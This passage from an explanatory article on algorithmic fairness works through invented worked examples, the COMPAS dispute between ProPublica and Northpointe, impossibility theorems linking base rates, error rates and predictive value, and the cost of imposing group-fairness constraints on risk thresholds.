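# Fairness criteria for classifiers when people respond to the decision rule, and which of them an evaluation should report

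## Classifiers, group error rates and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science, economics and law that studies whether decision rules treat groups of people equitably. The field usually studies binary classifiers, which are rules that take information about a person and return one of two answers. Courts, lenders, tax authorities and benefit offices use such rules to decide whom to punish, refuse or inspect. Some are statistical models fitted to past cases and others are a table of points or an official's habit, but the same arithmetic applies to all of them.

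Most proposed definitions of a fair classifier compare some rate of error or success across groups, and the popular ones usually cannot all hold at once. Nearly all of this research assumes that people behave the same way whatever the decision rule. A smaller literature allows for the rule to change behavior, which alters the case for one definition over another.

### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

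In this section, a "flag" is the unfavourable decision. "Positive" always means flagged, although a lender would more naturally use the word for an approved loan. The classifier is used to infer a fact that nobody can observe directly at the time, such as whether a person committed an offence or will default. For brevity, people for whom the fact is true are called "offenders" and everyone else is called "innocent". Each person is either an offender or innocent, and either flagged or not, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and cover two groups of 1,000 people each.

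| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Offenders not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Innocent people flagged (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Innocent people not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |

The base rate is the share of a group who are offenders: 50% in A and 20% in B.

Some rates describe how the classifier treated people, given what they did. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent people whom the classifier flags, which is 100 of 500 in A and 160 of 800 in B, so 20% in both. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of offenders whom it misses, also 20% in both. The true positive rate (TPR) is 1 minus the FNR, here 80%. (*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) instead uses "true positive rate" for correctly flagged offenders as a share of the whole population, which would make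 it 40% in A.) A classifier has error-rate balance, also known as equalised odds, if its FPR and FNR are each equal across groups, as they are here.

The disincentive, Δ, is the TPR minus the FPR. It is the increase in a person's chance of being flagged if they offend, and it is 60 percentage points in each group.

Other rates are calculated among people who received the same decision. One is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are offenders. PPV is 80% in A (400 of 500) and 50% in B (160 of 320), so the example is far from predictive parity, which requires equal PPV across groups. The classifier also flags 50% of A and 32% of B, so it fails selection-rate parity (demographic or statistical parity), which requires it to flag equal shares of each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers selection-rate parity well suited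 to hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, argue that the choice between these criteria depends on how people use the classifier. If its output is the decision, its mistakes harm people directly, and error-rate balance spreads that harm evenly, so an innocent person in the example has the same 20% risk of being flagged in either group. If a judge or an official weighs the output with other information, it matters more that a flag means the same thing for everyone. In the example it does not, because an official who treats all flags alike will be wrong about one in five flagged people from A and one in two from B.

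### Signals and risk estimates

The classifier in the table ignored group membership and used only the signal, which is the evidence about a person's conduct before group base rates are taken into account. A risk estimate is the probability that the person is an offender given both the signal and the group. When base rates differ, the same signal corresponds to different risk estimates in different groups.

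Suppose the evidence comes in four grades, and the share of offenders with each grade is the same in both groups, as is the share of innocent people with each grade. The last two columns follow from the base rates of 50% and 20%.

| Grade of evidence | Share of offenders | Share of the innocent | Risk in A | Risk in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 5% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% | 33% | 11% |
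| 3 | 30% | 15% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 (strongest) | 50% | 5% | 91% | 71% |

In group A, 150 of the 500 offenders and 75 of the 500 innocent people show grade 3, so the risk at that grade is 150 in 225, or 67%. In group B, 60 offenders and 120 innocent people show it, so the risk is 60 in 180, or 33%. Grade 3 is equally strong evidence in both groups, because in each it is twice as common among offenders as among the innocent. That ratio, 2, is its likelihood ratio. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is an offender given the evidence equal the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. Grade 3 therefore turns odds of 1 to 1 into 2 to 1 in group A, and odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 2 in group B.

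Flagging everyone at grade 3 or above produces the counts in the first table. This rule sets the same signal threshold for both groups but different risk thresholds, because the least risky person flagged has a 67% chance of being an offender in group A and a 33% chance in group B.

A common risk threshold instead flags everyone whose estimated risk exceeds the same number, say 50%. In group A that still means grade 3 and above, but in B it now means only grade 4. The rule flags 100 of B's 200 offenders and 40 of its 800 innocent people. B's FPR falls to 5%, its FNR rises to 50%, and its Δ drops to 45 points, while nothing changes in A. The choice between these two kinds of threshold is central to *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020), which points out that a uniform threshold on grades is typically a group-dependent threshold on risk, and vice versa.

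The risk estimates in the table are calibrated, meaning that in every group, a share *x* of the people given an estimate of *x* are offenders. Chouldechova's definition is slightly weaker, requiring only that people with the same score offend at the same rate in each group, even if that rate differs from the score. Calibration is easily confused with predictive parity, but Chouldechova warns that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold. This happens in the example under the shared 50% threshold, where 80% of flagged people in A are offenders against 71% in B, although every individual estimate is correct. Flagged people in A are a mixture of grades 3 and 4 and those in B are all grade 4, so the two averages need not be equal.

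### The dispute over COMPAS

These distinctions became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant). Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software scores their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that the scores were biased against black defendants. At the time, judges in nine US states received assessments of this kind at sentencing.

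The article opens with two arrests for petty theft. A black 18-year-old with juvenile misdemeanours scored 8 and faced no new charges in the next two years, while a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery scored 3 and later committed a grand theft. Two cases prove little, so the argument rests mainly on counts, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide on release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above "low" as a prediction of it. In this report, a flag is a score of 5 or more.

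| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (rearrest) | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely to have been flagged as white defendants who were not rearrested. Among defendants who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have not been flagged. ProPublica also fitted a regression that controlled for criminal history, age, gender and later reoffending, and reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

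Northpointe replied in a paper by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. It argued mainly that the test predicted equally well for both groups, so a judge could draw much the same conclusion from a higher-risk score whether the defendant was black or white. That is predictive parity, and the PPV row of ProPublica's own counts roughly supports it. Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently, as quoted in ProPublica's rejoinder. It also complained that grouping medium scores with high ones had inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, because black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged.

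The denominators are easy to confuse, and ProPublica confused them twice in these replies. In the rejoinder, it said the tool had misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants". But 45% is the share of black defendants *without a new arrest* whom the tool flagged. Among flagged black defendants, 37% had no new arrest. In the technical response, ProPublica correctly noted that a flag had a lower likelihood ratio for black defendants (1.61) than for white defendants (2.23), but wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Risk depends on the base rate as well as the likelihood ratio, and the base rate was higher for black defendants. As a result, 63% of flagged black defendants had a new arrest, against 59% of flagged white defendants.

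Neither mistake changes the central finding about error rates. Chouldechova examined the same data at every possible cut-off and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated but had unequal error rates at every cut-off. It also had predictive parity when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above any higher cut-off. Chouldechova also proved that an imperfect classifier with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ. This is now the textbook reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says both parties were right because they were measuring different things. The statistician Andrew Gelman made much the same point to ProPublica in 2016, saying that a system might look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant.

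There are two reasons to be careful with the data behind that verdict. The first is a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had *not* reoffended, so the file contained 998 too many reoffenders. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1% and made the published PPVs too high. The FPR is unaffected because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the FNR hardly changes. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's main evidence less than the figures that favour Northpointe, though it does not by itself show that predictive parity fails.

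The other reason is that an arrest records what the police did as well as what the defendant did. Cofone and Khern-Am-Nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, and they dispute that the gap in rearrest rates reflects a real gap in offending. If they are right, the problem affects both sides' numbers. A defendant who reoffended without being caught counts as innocent in ProPublica's FPR, and a defendant arrested because police patrol their neighbourhood more heavily counts as a correct prediction in Northpointe's PPV.

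### Two questions the dispute left open

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated the rearrest rates of 51% and 39% as facts about the defendants that the scores did not affect. Jung and colleagues object that almost all of the literature makes the same assumption. They instead treat behaviour as endogenous, meaning that it depends on the decision rule, so the rule helps to set the base rate.

For the invented groups, moving group B from the signal threshold to the common risk threshold cuts wrong decisions in that group from 200 to 140, provided that the same 200 people offend under either rule. But the move also lowers Δ in group B from 60 points to 45, so some people who refrained under the first rule might offend under the second. Whether they do may depend on the stakes, meaning the size of the fine, sentence or lost benefit that follows a flag. It may also depend on whether people can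 resort to gaming, which is changing the signal without changing the conduct it is meant to reveal.

COMPAS is an awkward case for this question because the score comes before the conduct it predicts. In ProPublica's counts, TPR minus FPR is 27 percentage points for black defendants and 29 for white defendants, but neither figure is an incentive in the ordinary sense, because later offending cannot change an earlier score. Treating TPR minus FPR as an incentive makes much more sense for a verdict, an audit or a fraud check, where the flag follows the act.

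The other open question is what harm the rule is supposed to reduce. Counting wrong decisions gives a missed offender the same weight as a wrongly flagged innocent person, and few people consistently think the two are equally bad. Chouldechova cites estimates for criminal risk assessment that put the weight of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. An authority could instead try to reduce the number of offences, as the court in Jung and colleagues' model does, or the punishment of innocent people. These aims can favour very different rules. For example, a rule that flags nobody never punishes an innocent person, but its Δ is zero.

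## Why the fairness criteria conflict

The two sides of the COMPAS dispute wanted properties that no realistic tool could have together, because PPV depends on both the base rate and the error rates. Chouldechova writes this relationship as a single equation, which can be derived from the table of outcomes in a few lines.

### One equation for three rates

Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN offenders, of whom the classifier flags a share TPR, so there are pN × TPR true positives. The remaining (1 − p)N people are innocent, which gives (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. The ratio (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of innocent people flagged for every offender flagged:

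(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In group A of the invented example, p is 50% and both PPV and TPR are 80%, so the right-hand side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In group B, p is 20%, PPV is 50% and TPR is 80%, so the right-hand side is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, which is also 20%.

Once p is fixed, any two of FPR, FNR and PPV determine the third. Two groups with different base rates can therefore match on two of the rates, but then they must differ on the other. With base rates of 50% in A and 20% in B, the possibilities include these:

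| Rates that match | FPR (A / B) | FNR (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR and FNR | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 50% |
| FNR and PPV | 20% / 5% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% |
| FPR and PPV | 5% / 5% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 80% |

Some combinations of FPR and PPV are impossible. Group B, for example, cannot have an FPR of 20% and a PPV of 80%. At that FPR, the rule would flag 160 innocent people, so a PPV of 80% would require it to flag 640 offenders as well, and B has only 200.

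The quality of the evidence also limits which error rates are achievable. With the four grades of evidence described earlier, no rule for group B reaches both an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 20%. Flagging only grade 4 gives an FPR of 5%, but it misses half the offenders and has a PPV of 71%. To match that FNR and PPV in group A, the authority would have to deliberately waste evidence about that group. It would flag 250 offenders and 100 innocent people, although flagging only grade 4 would catch the same 250 offenders and flag only 25 innocent people.

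Morgenstern and Roth explain the conflict through Bayes' rule. A flag is evidence with a likelihood ratio of TPR/FPR, so if error rates are equal but base rates differ, a flag leaves people in different groups with different odds of the predicted outcome, just as grade 3 evidence did. With the COMPAS base rates of 51% and 39%, exact predictive parity would have required FPR/TPR to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

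There is a small gap in the usual statement that only a perfect classifier escapes. A rule that never flags an innocent person has a PPV of 100% in every group, and it can miss 20% of offenders in each. It then has both predictive parity and error-rate balance despite being imperfect. Morgenstern and Roth close the gap by also requiring equal negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who are innocent. Prediction then has to be perfect if base rates differ. (A rule that is wrong about everyone also qualifies, but reversing its answers makes it perfect.)

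### The theorem for risk scores

A court often receives a score instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on such a score:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the negative class: innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: offenders have the same average score in both groups.

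They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the evidence permits perfect prediction.

The proof starts from calibration. Among people with score *v*, the scores add up to the number of offenders, so the average score in a whole group equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of offenders. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p) unless y is 1.

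The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. The left-hand side is then the same in both, so the base rates must be equal unless y = 1. In that case x = 0, so every offender scores 1 and every innocent person scores 0. When base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score always meets the three conditions. That score is useless for telling people apart, although better scores may also exist.

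The risk estimates from the four grades of evidence show the conflict. They are calibrated, and the evidence is equally strong in both groups. Yet the average estimate for innocent people is 29% in group A and 13% in group B, and for offenders it is 71% in A and 48% in B. Innocent people in A have higher estimates on average only because a larger share of group A offends.

The theorem covers scores that use group membership, scores with a random element, and the judgements of human officials. A yes-or-no classifier is the special case with two scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

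How close depends on the data. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, begin their own proof by splitting the difference between two groups' average scores into parts. For a calibrated score, their decomposition gives

(p_A − p_B) × [1 − (y_B − x_B)] = (1 − p_A)(x_A − x_B) + p_A(y_A − y_B)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the imbalance among innocent people and the imbalance among offenders. The left-hand side is the base-rate gap multiplied by how far the score falls short of separating offenders from innocent people in B. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.30 × 0.66, so the weighted average must be about 20 points, and the two imbalances are 16 and 23. A better score or a smaller base-rate gap would reduce them.

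### Selection-rate parity and the exact exceptions

The share of a group that a classifier flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which equals FPR + p × Δ. Under error-rate balance, FPR and Δ are the same in both groups, so the shares flagged differ by the base-rate gap times Δ. In the example, that difference is 0.30 × 60 = 18 points, with 50% flagged in A and 32% in B.

When base rates differ, selection-rate parity and error-rate balance can therefore both hold only if Δ is zero, meaning that the flag is unrelated to the outcome. Flagging a random 30% of each group satisfies both criteria, as does flagging nobody. Perfect prediction violates selection-rate parity, since it would flag 50% of A and 20% of B.

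Some summaries omit this exception. Kleinberg and colleagues say that selection-rate parity is inconsistent with their two balance conditions whenever base rates differ, but a score that is the same for everyone meets all three conditions. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) restates the classical result as saying that no two of the three main criteria can hold together unless prediction is perfect or the outcome is independent of group. The lottery is a counterexample to that wording too.

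Whether selection-rate parity conflicts with predictive parity depends on how predictive parity is defined. If it requires only equal PPV, both criteria can hold. For example, they hold if the authority flags 140 people in each group and 100 of the 140 are offenders, although the FNR is 80% in A and 50% in B. If predictive parity also requires equal NPV, both criteria cannot hold, because the selection rate, PPV and NPV together determine the base rate, which differs between the groups. Calibration has the same effect, since the average of a calibrated score is the base rate.

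| Pair of criteria | When both can hold despite unequal base rates |
|---|---|
| Error-rate balance and equal PPV | The rule flags no innocent people, or only innocent people |
| Error-rate balance and calibration | Prediction is perfect |
| Selection-rate parity and error-rate balance | The flag is unrelated to the outcome (Δ = 0) |
| Selection-rate parity and equal PPV | Often, with unequal error rates |
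| Selection-rate parity and calibration | Never |

In the table, error-rate balance and selection-rate parity apply to the whole distribution of scores when they share a row with calibration. The table also assumes two possible outcomes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends the conflicts to more than two outcomes and finds that selection-rate parity and error-rate balance can then both hold under strict conditions.

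Researchers on educational and employment tests had already found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of fairness could not all hold together, as Matsui Smola and Smola recount. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines seven common measures and finds that no more than three can hold together. It identifies 12 combinations, seven pairs and five triples, to which no further measure can be added.

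Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite checklist of group comparisons leaves some other comparison violated, even when base rates are equal. This is a limited objection to checklists, because the violated comparison is a difference in the average of some function of people's recorded features, and the proof doesn't show that this difference is morally important. For example, two groups might pass every familiar test and differ only in shoe size.

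### How far approximate versions escape

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and three papers relax it or apply the criteria to different outputs in an attempt to avoid the theorems' conclusions.

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the score to be exactly calibrated, but require exactly equal error rates only for the decisions made by applying a single cut-off to that score. They prove that a decision rule can come from a calibrated score with a common cut-off *c* if and only if, in every group, its positive predictive value (PPV) is at least *c* and its negative predictive value (NPV) is more than 1 − *c*.

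The invented classifier meets this test at a cut-off of 50%. Its PPV is 80% in A and 50% in B, and its NPV is 80% in A and 94% in B. A suitable score assigns 80% to flagged people in A, 50% to flagged people in B, 20% to unflagged people in A and 6% to unflagged people in B. This score is calibrated, everyone who scores at least 50% receives a flag, and both error rates are 20% in both groups.

But the new score achieves this by discarding information. In group B, it combines 180 people whose evidence implies a 33% risk with 140 whose evidence implies 71%, and assigns them all a 50% risk. An official who saw the original evidence would have reason to treat the two sets of people differently. The PPVs also remain 80% and 50%, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that their method leaves predictive values unequal.

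They applied it to the Broward County COMPAS scores, with a cut-off of 54%, and eliminated the error-rate gaps while preserving calibration. They also used a US household survey with more than 1,800 features to simulate a lender that approves only applicants with at least about a 90% chance of paying, and compared people with more and less education. In this simulation they equalised only the rate at which the lender refuses people who would pay, which is the FPR if a refusal is the flag. The rate had been 20.5% for the more educated group and 33.9% for the less educated group, and it became 27.3% for both. The lender's loss, on the paper's scale, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive features out of the model was worse for the lender and both groups, with a loss of 0.591 and refusal rates of 39.7% and 48.2%.

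Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, tried to reduce violations of selection-rate parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity at the same time. Their method sorts scores into bins, then moves some people between bins with probabilities that depend on their group. An optimiser chooses the probabilities so that no bin has a gap above a set tolerance. They tested the method on six tasks from the American Community Survey, a heart-disease dataset and COMPAS.

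In two comparisons with rival methods, they set each tolerance at half the smaller of the gaps left by the original model and the rival. These are the largest gaps in any bin on data that the optimiser had not seen, in percentage points:

| Criterion | First comparison: before / after | Second comparison: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | 1.2 / 0.9 | 2.1 / 1.1 |
| Error-rate balance | 2.7 / 1.7 | 3.3 / 1.4 |
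| Predictive parity | 10.9 / 9.9 | 14.7 / 15.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but neither did the violation of predictive parity, which was by far the largest at the start. Hsu and colleagues suggest that poor calibration of their underlying models may be the cause. Even so, these results give little support to their conclusion that trade-offs between fairness definitions can be negligible.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) make the most optimistic case in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They allowed groups to differ by up to 0, 2, 5 or 10 percentage points on each of FPR, FNR and PPV, and counted the feasible combinations on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With 5 points, they found many feasible combinations when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both rates were near 50%.

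They then looked for real examples in five datasets, covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. For each combination of outcome and grouping, they searched for a list of people to select that kept all three gaps small and in which 30% of people were false positives. Only 3 of the 32 combinations had no such list at any length. One of the three was the German exam in Ukraine, where the base rate was 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. Such a list did exist for travel times across racial groups in New York, even though the base rates differed by a similar amount, ranging from 49% to 69%.

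This search used the true outcomes. It shows that suitable lists exist, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find them, and Bell and colleagues leave open how it could.

A tolerance in percentage points is also lenient when flags are rare. Suppose a rule flags 25 people in group A, including 20 offenders, and 10 people in group B, including 8 offenders. PPV is 80% and FNR is 96% in both groups. The FPRs are 1% in A and 0.25% in B. That gap would pass even a 2-point tolerance, but an innocent person in A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in B.

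### No-Free-Fairness

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) compares groups by ratios for this kind of reason and because some regulations do. For example, under the "four-fifths rule" in the US, no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the most-selected group's. The paper's results concern a single measure of loss, such as the share of wrong decisions, so they do not depend on a conflict between definitions of fairness.

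The main theorem has a short proof. If two groups have the same average loss, the overall average equals that loss, so it cannot be lower than the lowest average loss achievable in the group that is harder to classify. In the invented example, every rule based on the four grades misclassifies at least 20% of group A, while a 50% risk threshold misclassifies only 14% of group B. Equalizing total error rates therefore requires avoidable mistakes in group B and raises the overall error rate to at least 20%, compared with 17% if each group gets its most accurate rule.

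This holds even when base rates are equal, since a group can be harder to classify because the evidence about it is weaker. Than proves the same bound for a limited family of models, where the unavoidable error comes from patterns the models cannot represent, however much data they have. Neither result rules out error-rate balance. Flagging nobody brings the FPR to zero in every group, so the FPR alone does not have the unavoidable error that the theorem requires.

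Than's result on learning from limited data is less convincing. It covers tasks for which a perfect rule exists, and concerns the ratio of the error rate outside a chosen group to the error rate inside it. For any learning method, some task makes the expected ratio at least 1/4. Than concludes that limited data makes unequal performance unavoidable, but the bound allows a ratio of 1, which is equal performance. The proof does show that the method will make many mistakes. It constructs a task with at least twice as many distinct situations as data points, and the method can only guess about the situations it has not seen. Than also infers that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, but the bound behind that claim applies to every learning method, whether or not it enforces fairness.

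### Base rates as a given

All of these results take base rates as given. Kleinberg and colleagues allow outcomes to come from any process, but in their model the scores people receive don't change those outcomes. Bell and colleagues treat base rates as known in advance, because anyone can calculate them from the dataset.

Morgenstern and Roth make the same assumption to derive the conflict and then drop it, arguing that base rates in criminal justice are the sum of many individual decisions. Somerstep and colleagues point out that people dismiss equal base rates as a pathological exception because they assume the policymaker has no control over the outcomes.

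Chouldechova's identity still holds when people respond to the rule, because it follows by arithmetic from any table of outcomes. But their response may change the base rate p as well as FPR and TPR, so an authority that compares two rules using last year's base rates could get the error rates, the PPV and the number of offences wrong for any rule it has not yet tried.

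## The best rule when behaviour is fixed

If the same people offend whatever the authority does, the authority only has to decide whom to flag from imperfect evidence. A common risk threshold then minimises the total harm from its mistakes. Defenders of this rule also consider it fair because it holds everyone to the same standard.

### Deriving the threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of flagging an innocent person instead of leaving them alone, and C_FN the cost of leaving an offender alone instead of flagging them. A person with an estimated risk of r is innocent with probability 1 − r, so flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of r × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when r × C_FN exceeds (1 − r) × C_FP, which rearranges to

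r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, which minimises the total number of mistakes. If flagging an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing an offender, the ratio in William Blackstone's maxim about guilty men going free, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. The estimates that Chouldechova cites instead treat a false negative as the worse mistake, by a factor of 2.6 or 15, which gives thresholds of 28% and 6%.

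*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives an equivalent formula and simplifies it for bail, where detaining a defendant costs the same whether or not they would have reoffended, and prevents a crime only if they would have. The threshold is then the cost of a detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, a judge should detain anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%.

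Group membership may help to estimate r, but it appears nowhere else in the formula. So if the costs are the same for everyone, the same threshold is best for each group and for the whole population.

In the invented groups, flagging grade 3 evidence and above gave both groups the same error rates. But that rule flags people in group B with grade 3 evidence and not people in group A with grade 2 evidence, although both have a 33% risk. Unless the right threshold is exactly 33%, one of those decisions is a mistake.

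### What equal rates cost in Broward County

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proved a general version of this result and estimated how much it matters. When risk varies continuously, the best unconstrained rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. Under selection-rate parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule sets a separate threshold for each group, except in the unlikely case that the thresholds coincide.

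The proof for equal FPRs works by exchange. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk members of a group and releases some riskier ones. Most of the low-risk detainees would not have reoffended, so releasing one lowers the FPR more, on average, than detaining a riskier person raises it. A court can therefore release a few low-risk detainees and detain a larger number of riskier people without changing the FPR, which prevents more crime. This exchange can improve any rule except one that sets a risk threshold for each group.

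To estimate how much less violent crime would be prevented under each of three fairness constraints, the researchers used 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. They trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent offence within two years, using every available feature except race. They then fixed the share of defendants detained at 30%, to match the share whom COMPAS had scored 5 or above, and looked for the thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible under each constraint. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

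| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal FPR | 14% | 7% |
| Selection-rate parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means the common threshold would have released the person. The increase is in violent crime by released defendants, compared with what would occur under the common threshold.

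The common threshold also produced large disparities. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The sizes of these losses are uncertain. Few defendants wait two years for trial, so detaining someone before trial would prevent only part of the crime counted in the study. The study's stated inclusion rule also seems to share the follow-up error that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's file. The direction of the result is more certain, because a constrained rule can never do better than the best unconstrained one.

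Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that equalising FPRs can hurt both groups. They suppose the right threshold is 25%, meaning that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising FPRs in Broward County would require thresholds of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round but then describes the white threshold as the stricter one.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would go to jail without sufficient reason. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% would go free, and if most violent crime happens within communities, black communities would suffer most of the resulting harm.

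This argument depends on adding up gains and losses within each group. A black defendant with a 28% risk is better off under the constraint. The group as a whole loses only if the harm to potential victims outweighs that defendant's liberty, an assumption already built into the choice of 25%.

### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, whereas the FPR, FNR and PPV are averages that include people far from it. If the risk estimates are accurate, PPV is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how far above it they are. This problem, which economists call infra-marginality, is why the invented groups had unequal PPVs and FPRs under a 50% threshold.

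Even when two groups have the same base rate, and so the same average risk, one can have more people at both extremes. The same threshold will then usually produce different error rates for the two groups.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023, expanded journal version) gives a medical example in which a flag is a recommendation to have a blood test for diabetes. In its survey data on about 15,000 US adults, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would select 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it would select 79% and 67% respectively. Screening 75% of each group would require thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans, so some Asian Americans would miss a test worth having and some white Americans would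 have a test not worth having.

They also prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions (in a precise mathematical sense), no rule that minimises expected costs has equal selection rates or equal FPRs.

A gap in FPRs is therefore poor evidence that an authority applies a stricter threshold to one group, and closing the gap is poor evidence of an improvement. Corbett-Davies and Goel showed this by making the Broward County risk estimates worse for black defendants. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger blocks, gave everyone in a block its average risk, and kept the threshold at 25%. By the time the FPRs were equal, the probability that a randomly chosen black reoffender had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen black non-reoffender had fallen from 76% to 57%, where 50% is chance.

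They also imagine prosecutors who start charging many more black people with minor drug offences. If the new defendants pose little risk of violence, the court releases them before trial. The FPR for black defendants falls because the denominator includes more non-reoffenders, but the change has helped nobody.

### Conditions on the argument

The fairness of a common threshold depends on the quality of the risk estimates, which calibration does not guarantee. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues give an example in which 20% of defendants reoffend in both the black and white groups. A tool sorts black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but leaves out information that would distinguish among white defendants and gives them all 20%. The estimates are calibrated in both groups, but a judge who detains everyone above 30% will detain some black defendants and no white ones.

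Leaving out group membership can also distort the estimates. COMPAS scores did not account for gender, and in Broward County women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Applying the same cut-off therefore held women to a stricter risk standard.

The argument also holds only if costs do not vary by group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds. They also accept that a single threshold may be wrong when "equilibrium effects" outweigh the immediate costs and benefits of decisions.

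The case for a common threshold is strongest in the diabetes example, because the person who takes the test bears most of its burden and receives most of its benefit. The best rule for the population is also the one each patient would choose, given the same information. With bail or punishment, the flagged person is harmed and other people benefit. The same formula minimises total harm, but the people who are harmed may still have a legitimate complaint.

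### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) reaches a related conclusion without appealing to costs. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, including calibration within groups, equal FPR, equal FNR, equal PPV and selection-rate parity, and asks which of them a fair predictive algorithm must satisfy. One perfectly fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness.

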